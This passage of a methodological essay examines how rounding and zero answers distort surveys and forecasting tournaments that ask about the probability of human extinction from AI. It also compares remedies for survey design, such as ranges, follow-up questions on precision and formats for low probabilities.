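The mean of the five answers is 15.2 percent, but the mean of the beliefs could be anywhere from 8.1 to 22.3 percent. These bounds are 14.2 points apart, which equals the average step. Elena's answer accounts for 10 of those points. If her other answers showed that she uses steps of 10, the bounds would narrow to 12.1 and 18.3 percent.

These bounds allow for every person's rounding error to go in the same direction, so unlike a margin of error, they would be the same for a survey of 5,000 people with the same mix of answers and steps. In practice, many of the errors cancel. If they are equally likely to go up or down, the mean of a large group is nearly right however coarsely its members round.

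The share of people above a threshold doesn't benefit from this cancelling. Suppose three large groups have identical beliefs, which follow the exponential curve with a mean of 16 percent used earlier, and the groups differ only in their steps:

| Steps | Share answering 10 or more | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 11 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 63 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 73 | 10 | 15.7 |

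The means and medians are almost the same, but the share at 10 percent or more is 18 points higher in the group that rounds to the nearest 10 than in the group that rounds to the nearest 1. Everyone in the coarsest group who believes the probability is between 5 and 10 percent says 10, and so counts toward that share.

A comparison of researchers with the public can mislead even if everyone answers honestly. In the American data, people with more education and higher scores on tests of memory and reasoning rounded less. If the public also rounds p(doom) more coarsely than researchers do, a headline comparing the share of each group that answered 10 percent or more would make the public look more worried than it is.

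### When the true interval is wider

The method's weak point is that people's beliefs may be much vaguer than their other answers suggest. Carla's answers of 5 and 15 show that she sometimes uses steps of 5, but not that she could tell a 10 percent chance of extinction from a 20 percent chance.

*On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) tests whether a person's belief is imprecise without using the roundness of their answers. The Survey of Economic Expectations asked Americans for the lowest and highest amounts that $1,000 in a stock fund could be worth after a year, and then for the percent chance that it would be worth more than a certain sum. That sum was often below the person's own minimum, so someone with one settled belief should have answered close to 100. If someone says 60 when their own limits imply 90, their belief covers at least the range from 60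 to 90.

On all three subjects Gouret examined (stocks, household income and future Social Security benefits), more than half of the answers of 50 were rounded this grossly. A substantial share of the other multiples of 10 were too. Manski and Molinari had assumed that an answer such as 30 stands for a range no wider than 25 to 35, which is evidently too narrow for many people.

Another explanation for some of these contradictions is that people may use "lowest possible" loosely, to mean "unlikely to be lower". In an earlier study, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that their income would fall below roughly the level they had called the lowest possible. Gouret therefore allows some probability outside the stated limits, and his results still hold.

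Younger people were more likely than older people to round grossly on the question about benefits at age 70. The event is further away for them, and they have had less reason to think about it. This is a small piece of evidence that people would round more grossly on questions about AI in 2100 than on questions about next year's income. A survey team could test this by asking for the earliest year in which human-level AI could possibly arrive, and then for the chance that it arrives three years before that. A researcher who says 2035 and then gives 20 percent for 2032 has a belief that covers at least the range from about 0 to 20 percent.

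Until someone runs such a test, the interval for Carla's p(doom) is best treated as a minimum width. Giving everyone an interval of 0 to 100 would avoid excluding anyone's actual probability, but it would make the survey uninformative.

### Very low probabilities in the XPT

The forecasters in the XPT could give numbers far below 1 percent, and many did. The tournament had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. These were the median probabilities of human extinction from AI, in percent:

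| By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38 | 3 |

Rounding can't explain the gap for 2100. Even if the experts' median of 3 percent stands for a belief of only 2.5 percent, that is still more than six times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The 0.38 may be less exact than it looks, since it could be the average of two middle answers such as 0.25 and 0.5. There were only about 30 AI experts, so one or two different answers could have moved their median noticeably.

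A form that accepted only whole percentages would have hidden most of these differences. The superforecasters' medians would have been 0% for all three dates, although their median for 2100 is 3,800 times their median for 2030. The two groups would also have appeared to agree in their forecasts for 2030, both with medians of 0%, although the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters'.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. Later results haven't shown which side to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on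 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Of the nonzero answers on AI extinction by 2100, the lowest 5 percent were below about one in a million and the highest 5 percent were above 37 percent. Among superforecasters alone, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. When answers are compared by ratio, rounding 0.001 percent down to 0 matters far more than rounding 9 percent up to 10.

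### What to do with a zero

Seven of the 163 people who answered the question about AI extinction by 2100 gave exactly 0, and six of the seven were superforecasters. They probably didn't mean that extinction from AI is impossible. Someone who reports whole percentages rounds any probability under half a percent to 0, whether it is 1 in 250 or 1 in a billion. The XPT's forecasters could use decimals, so their zeros more likely stand for extremely small probabilities of unknown size.

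Zeros cause trouble because analysts often average widely spread probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1 to 1 percent is as large as the step from 1 to 10. They usually use the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers. The geometric mean of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent is 1 percent, because their product is 1 and its cube root is 1. If a fourth person answers 0, the product becomes 0 and so does the geometric mean, whatever the other three said. Averaging the logarithms directly doesn't work either, because 0 has no logarithm.

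Some analysts average odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) instead of probabilities. This doesn't help with answers rounded to 0, since a probability of 0 also has odds of 0.

An analyst therefore has to do something with the zeros first, and the choice can determine the result. The table shows four choices for the invented answers 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, in percent:

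| Treatment of the zero | Geometric mean | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0 | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Leave it out | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Replace it with 0.25 percent | 0.71 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| Replace it with one in a quadrillion | 0.0006 | 0.55 | 2.8 |

Replacing 0% with 0.25% makes sense for a person who reports whole percentages, because 0.25% is the middle of the range from 0% to 0.5%. But 0.25% is too high for a forecaster who could have entered that number and entered 0% instead.

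Analysts of the XPT have handled the zeros in different ways. One left them out of every average, arguing that nobody can be infinitely sure of humanity's survival. This excludes the most sceptical people and so raises the averages. Another plotted the zeros as one in a quadrillion, included them in the interquartile range and left them out of the standard deviation.

Without the seven answers of zero, the geometric mean of the forecasters' answers is equivalent to about a 0.4 percent risk of AI extinction by 2100. Replacing the zeros with 0.25 percent leaves the figure at about 0.4 percent, but replacing them with one in a quadrillion lowers it to about 0.1 percent. So how an analyst interprets the answers of about 4 percent of the forecasters can change the group's figure by a factor of more than three.

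The problem would be worse in ESPAI, where a quarter of the respondents in 2022 gave 0 for an extremely bad outcome, so the answers have no usable geometric mean. Leaving out the zeros would also raise the median from 5 percent to at least 10, because about 64 percent of the remaining respondents gave 10 percent or more. For data like these, it is better to keep the zeros and report the median, which would be the same if those answers were tiny probabilities instead, as long as they make up less than half of the total.

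### Percentages and odds

Which numbers count as round depends on the scale. People who answer in percent favor 1, 5 and 10, while people who answer in odds favor 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Only 1 and 10 percent appear on both lists. A belief of 1 in 1,000 is a round number in odds, but in percent the respondent has to type a decimal, 0.1. A belief of 15 percent is easy to give in percent but becomes 1 in 6.7 in odds.

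Rounding to powers of ten is very coarse across the whole scale, because neighbouring values always differ by a factor of ten. Rounding to whole percentages is much finer in the middle of the scale, but it can't distinguish very small probabilities, because everything from 1 in 201 down to impossible becomes 0%. An analyst looking for heaping in low-probability forecasts should therefore count powers of ten as well as multiples of 5.

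The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2 percent when they answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they filled in "1 in X". The odds version also gave them examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, so the drop can't be attributed to rounding or the format alone.

### Remedies and their costs

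The easiest improvement is for survey teams to publish how many people gave each answer. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, while the median was about 15 percent. A reader who saw only the median would not suspect that the largest cluster of answers was near the bottom of the scale. A table of counts takes up half a page, and its only real drawback is that an unusual answer in a small subgroup might identify someone. To infer the step each person rounds to, analysts also need each respondent's full set of answers, which AI Impacts released for its 2023 survey.

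Ranges would help people express vague beliefs. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting respondents give either a single percentage or a range. Ben could then say "5 to 15" and Carla could say "10". But the survey would take longer, and people would round the ends of their ranges too. They may also mean different things by a range. One person might include every value that seems possible, and another only the values that seem likely, so the instructions have to specify which to include. The headline would need two medians, one for the lower ends and one for the upper ends, and journalists may well quote the more dramatic one.

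A follow-up question about precision is quicker to answer, and would take Anna and Ben only one more click each. Asking whether a number is right to the nearest 1, 5 or 10 points, or rougher than that, would give the rounding interval directly. But the answers would rely on people knowing how they round, and the German survey of inflation forecasts gives reason to doubt that they do. Because rounding habits vary by subject, the follow-up has to come right after the extinction question, not once at the end of the survey.

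Another approach is to make everyone round to the same steps. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* asked older people in India to put up to 10 beans on a plate to show how likely they were to reach a certain age. This rounds every answer to the nearest 10 percent, so differences in rounding can't reverse the order of two people's answers. The task is also easy to explain. It would work poorly for p(doom), though, because someone whose estimate is 4 percent and someone whose estimate is 0.004 percent would both leave the plate empty.

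In a randomised comparison on health questions, respondents who marked a sliding scale from 0 to 100 gave fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100 than those who typed a number, especially if they had little skill with numbers. The sliding-scale answers were related to respondents' health about as closely as the typed ones, or slightly more closely. But an answer of 47 on a sliding scale may mean only that the respondent clicked a little to the left of the middle. A sliding scale would reduce heaping on round numbers without making people's beliefs more precise, and analysts would lose the evidence they use to infer how coarsely each person rounds.

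Surveys should let people express low probabilities. ESPAI's respondents can already type 0.1, but some may assume that they should give whole numbers, and a short note that decimals are welcome would correct that. A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests first asking which range the chance falls in (1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then asking for a figure within that range. Someone who would otherwise type 0 has to choose an order of magnitude, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

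However, the new form may change the answers it is meant to record. A list that runs down to 1 in a billion makes such numbers look reasonable, and a respondent without a firm view may choose a lower one as a result. A note with 0.01 percent as its example could have a similar effect. Survey teams can measure this by giving the new form to a random half of the respondents and the old one to the rest. If the new form produces a smaller share of answers at 10 percent or more, as well as fewer answers of zero, it has done more than let people express small probabilities, because anyone who believed 10 percent could have typed it on either form.
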